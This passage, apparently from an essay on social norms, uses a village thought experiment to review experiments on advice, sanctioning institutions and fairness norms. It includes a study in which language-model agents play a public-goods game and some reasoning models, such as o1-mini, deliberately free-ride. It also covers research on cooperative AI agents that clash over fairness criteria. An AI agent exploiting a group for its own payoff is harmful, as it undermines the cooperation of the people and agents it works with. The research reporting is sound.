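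The "bad" advice is a correlated equilibrium, so in theory it should sustain itself as well as the good advice does, but it hardly did. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that it is particularly hard to get people to follow a scheme that leaves them worse off than the equilibria they could reach without it.

Part of the reason may be that, under the bad advice, a player who is told to press gains little by obeying. She earns 6 on average if she obeys and 5.67 if she disobeys, provided that the other player always obeys. With the compliance that Duffy and Feltovich observed, those averages become about 5.36 and 5.38, so the incentive to obey disappears. But this can't be the whole explanation, because players who were told to give way also obeyed the bad advice less often, 63% of the time compared with 78% under the Nash advice. Under both kinds of advice, such a player knows that the other has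 been told to press, and she gains 3 by obeying if he obeys. Players may have expected less obedience from others when the advice was bad.

This qualifies the claim that enforcement can sustain nearly any rule. The players in Abbink and colleagues' experiment kept up a wasteful norm, but they could punish one another, while Duffy and Feltovich's players had only an announcement. A chief whose rule makes the villagers poorer would probably need villagers who already punish disobedience, whereas a chief with a helpful rule might win followers through the announcement alone. The orchard can't show this difference because its scripted villagers enforce both rules equally well.

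Even the good advice helped players less than the theory predicts. They averaged 5.44 points with it and 5.39 across all rounds without recommendations, and average payoffs did not differ significantly between the four kinds of advice. People can follow advice often enough to change the pattern of play without earning noticeably more.

### What a newcomer would see in such a group

Suppose villagers obey their chief 75% of the time, about as often as Duffy and Feltovich's players followed the good advice. A newcomer is trying to work out which of two chiefs they obey, and the two chiefs disagree every day. Each day the villagers do what one chief says, the odds that he is their chief are multiplied by 3. If the villagers obeyed 90% of the time, the odds would be multiplied by 9. Starting from even odds, the newcomer would need between five and six days on average to become 95% sure at 75%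 obedience, and between two and three days at 90%. Imperfect obedience therefore delays the newcomer but doesn't prevent them from working out which chief the villagers obey.

Obedience that changes over time is a more serious problem. Under both the bad and the very good advice, players at first followed about 75% of the recommendations to give way, but this fell to just over 50% by the end. Someone who had watched only the early rounds would have trusted the adviser considerably at the point when the players were starting to trust it less. Methods that gradually discount old evidence, such as fixed share, would help.

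The players were also more likely to follow a recommendation if following had served them well in earlier rounds, though this explained only a small part of their behaviour. A newcomer's choices would therefore give the other players evidence about the adviser. If she presses when the adviser told her to give way, and her partner presses as advised, both get nothing and the partner has a reason to trust the adviser less. In the scripted village, a newcomer's mistake could not reduce the villagers' trust in their chief.

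### Choosing a group with or without sanctions

A newcomer may also be able to choose which group to join, which is a different problem from working out which institution a group follows. A villager might predict perfectly that Chief A's followers will scold her for picking plums, and move to the next village for that reason. Her trust in Chief A would still be high, because trust here concerns only predictions about punishment.

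In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let people choose repeatedly between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group whose members could not. Many participants initially preferred the group without sanctions but switched over time. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which adapts the experiment for language models, reports that 93% of the participants in the original experiment had chosen the group with sanctions by the final periods.

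In the adapted version, seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, each agent joins one of the two groups and decides how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the group's members, regardless of how much each one put in. In the group with sanctions, members can then spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment takes 3 away from the recipient.

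Suppose all seven agents are in the group with sanctions and six of them contribute everything. The seventh keeps its 20 tokens and gives up the 4.6 that contributing them would have returned to it, so it gains 15.4 by free-riding. If each of the others spends one token to punish it, it loses 18, and contributing becomes the better choice. But as in the village, each punisher would rather leave the punishing to the others.

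Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call the group with sanctions a "sanctioning institution", but it has no chief to declare what is punishable. Members can see what others contributed and must judge for themselves how little is too little, so they still need to agree on what to punish, as the five villagers did.

The table shows the results for people and for six of the nine model settings. A free-rider is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

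| Participants | Average contribution out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Free-riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% in the final periods | Close to 0% in the final periods | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
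| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |

The top two models are conventional language models, while the o1 and o3 models were trained to reason at length before answering. Overall, the reasoning models contributed less and were less likely to join the group with sanctions. One o1-mini agent correctly explained that the group without sanctions had no way to enforce cooperation, and it chose to free-ride there because contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

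Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that reasoning ability leads models to make choices that are individually rational but bad for the group. Their results give mixed support for this. When they set o3-mini to reason harder, its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6. Free-riding fell to zero at medium effort but rose to almost 30% at high effort, though the high-effort figures come from a single run. The reasoning models also differ from the conventional ones in size and training, which might explain the difference in their behaviour.

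The contrast between Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini remained when the researchers varied the game's numbers and when they retold the game as a story. But they ran the experiments between January and March 2025, and several generations of models have appeared since, nearly all of them able to reason at length. The study shows that a more capable model isn't necessarily more cooperative, but we can't tell from it how today's models would choose.

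People also punished more than they rewarded, while all the models did the opposite. The researchers wonder whether the models understand deterrence at all. The models may instead have favoured rewards because a reward only transfers a token from the giver to the recipient, whereas each punishment destroys 4 tokens in total. GPT-4o never punished and had the highest average earnings of any model, although Llama-3.3-70B contributed more.

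It is also unclear whether GPT-4o's groups could have defended themselves against free-riders, because they had none. Putting one o1-mini agent among six GPT-4o agents would show whether the GPT-4o agents start to punish, and whether the o1-mini agent then contributes or leaves. The o1-mini agent might also persuade the others to free-ride, which would never happen in a scripted group.

### When agents disagree about what is fair

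Agents that all want to cooperate may still fail because they judge fairness differently. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) consider two companies that separately train AI systems to negotiate for them. Each system learns a reasonable way to share the gains from a deal, but the two ways may conflict.

One of their games can be retold with two villagers who earn nothing unless they pick the same crop. This time the villagers differ in how much they gain from each crop.

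| | Villager 2 picks apples | Villager 2 picks plums |
|---|---|---|
| **Villager 1 picks apples** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Villager 1 picks plums** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Someone who wants the highest total will choose apples, which give 5, over plums, which give 4. Someone who cares most about the worse-off villager will choose plums, which leave nobody with less than 2. A third criterion, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the two payoffs. It favours tossing a coin between the crops, because the villagers would then average 3 and 1.5, and the product of 4.5 is higher than the 4 that either crop gives alone.

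All these criteria are impartial in that they would give the same result if the villagers swapped names. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 for apples and 2 and 3 for plums, a fair coin toss would satisfy every impartial criterion, and a chief could settle the matter by tossing a coin each morning. With the payoffs in the table, however, the villagers can disagree about whether to toss the coin.

Stastny and colleagues tested two kinds of learner. The first, called LOLA, takes into account how its behaviour affects what the other agent learns. The second cooperates according to a chosen criterion and punishes a partner who defects. After training agents in pairs, the researchers matched each agent with new partners from other training runs. In games with only one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, new partners usually cooperated. In games like the one above, they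 did somewhat worse than agents that had trained together when both used the same criterion, and much worse when their criteria differed.

The punishing agents could make the disagreement worse. In a more complicated game, where agents collect coins on a grid, an agent sometimes mistook its partner's attempt at a more equal split for cheating and retaliated. The two agents were following different impartial rules. A newcomer who brought a norm from one village to another could provoke the same reaction, and both sides would think they were upholding the rules.

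The researchers' remedy is a *norm-adaptive* agent, which can switch between norms. The agent has a list of acceptable criteria and starts with one of them. If its partner seems to be following a different criterion from the list, the agent picks again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the criteria on its list. Suppose both villagers accept both the highest-total and the worst-off criteria, but start with different ones. If both pick again after every mismatch, they have an even chance of agreeing each time, so they will need two tries on average. In the tests of the matrix game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no criterion in common.

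A stubborn partner can exploit a flexible one. If Villager 1 accepts either criterion and Villager 2 accepts only the one that favours plums, they will pick plums, and Villager 1 will earn 2 instead of 4. The next table gives the average payoffs for each combination, without counting the harvests lost while the villagers search for agreement.

| | Villager 2 is flexible | Villager 2 insists on plums |
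|---|---|---|
| **Villager 1 is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Villager 1 insists on apples** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is another hawk–dove game. Each villager does best by insisting while the other is flexible, and both do worst when both insist. Flexibility resolves their disagreement about crops, but they still disagree about who should be flexible.

Stastny and colleagues also show that no strategy can avoid this trade-off altogether. Suppose Villager 1 plays his strategy from an equilibrium built around apples, while Villager 2 plays a strategy from an equilibrium built around plums. Villager 1 can't average more than the 2 he gets in the plum equilibrium. If he could, he would gain by switching to his apple strategy there, so it wouldn't be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, Villager 2 can't average more than 1. Any strategy that reliably does better against a stubborn stranger must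 therefore give the stranger some reason to be stubborn.

The trade-off doesn't arise among scripted villagers, since a newcomer loses nothing by adapting to them. But if the others can learn, a newcomer known for adapting to any local norm gives them a reason to insist on whichever norm suits them. This is a problem for the proposal that AI agents should detect a group's norms and adjust to them, at least where the group can predict the adjustment and gains from it.

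Adding two chiefs would not necessarily help either. If Chief A announces apples and Chief B announces plums, each villager may back the chief whose announcement benefits them more. A newcomer could observe them indefinitely without learning which chief had authority, because neither would have it until one of the villagers gave in. Her own choice of crop might decide which chief gained authority.

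Stastny and colleagues' agents had an easier task than real negotiators would. They knew each other's payoffs, and their designers had given them the list of criteria and the rule for switching. An agent without that knowledge would first have to work out whether its partner had a different idea of fairness or was just greedy. A villager who insists on plums might sincerely want to protect the worse-off, but she is the worse-off villager under apples, so she might also just want more for herself.
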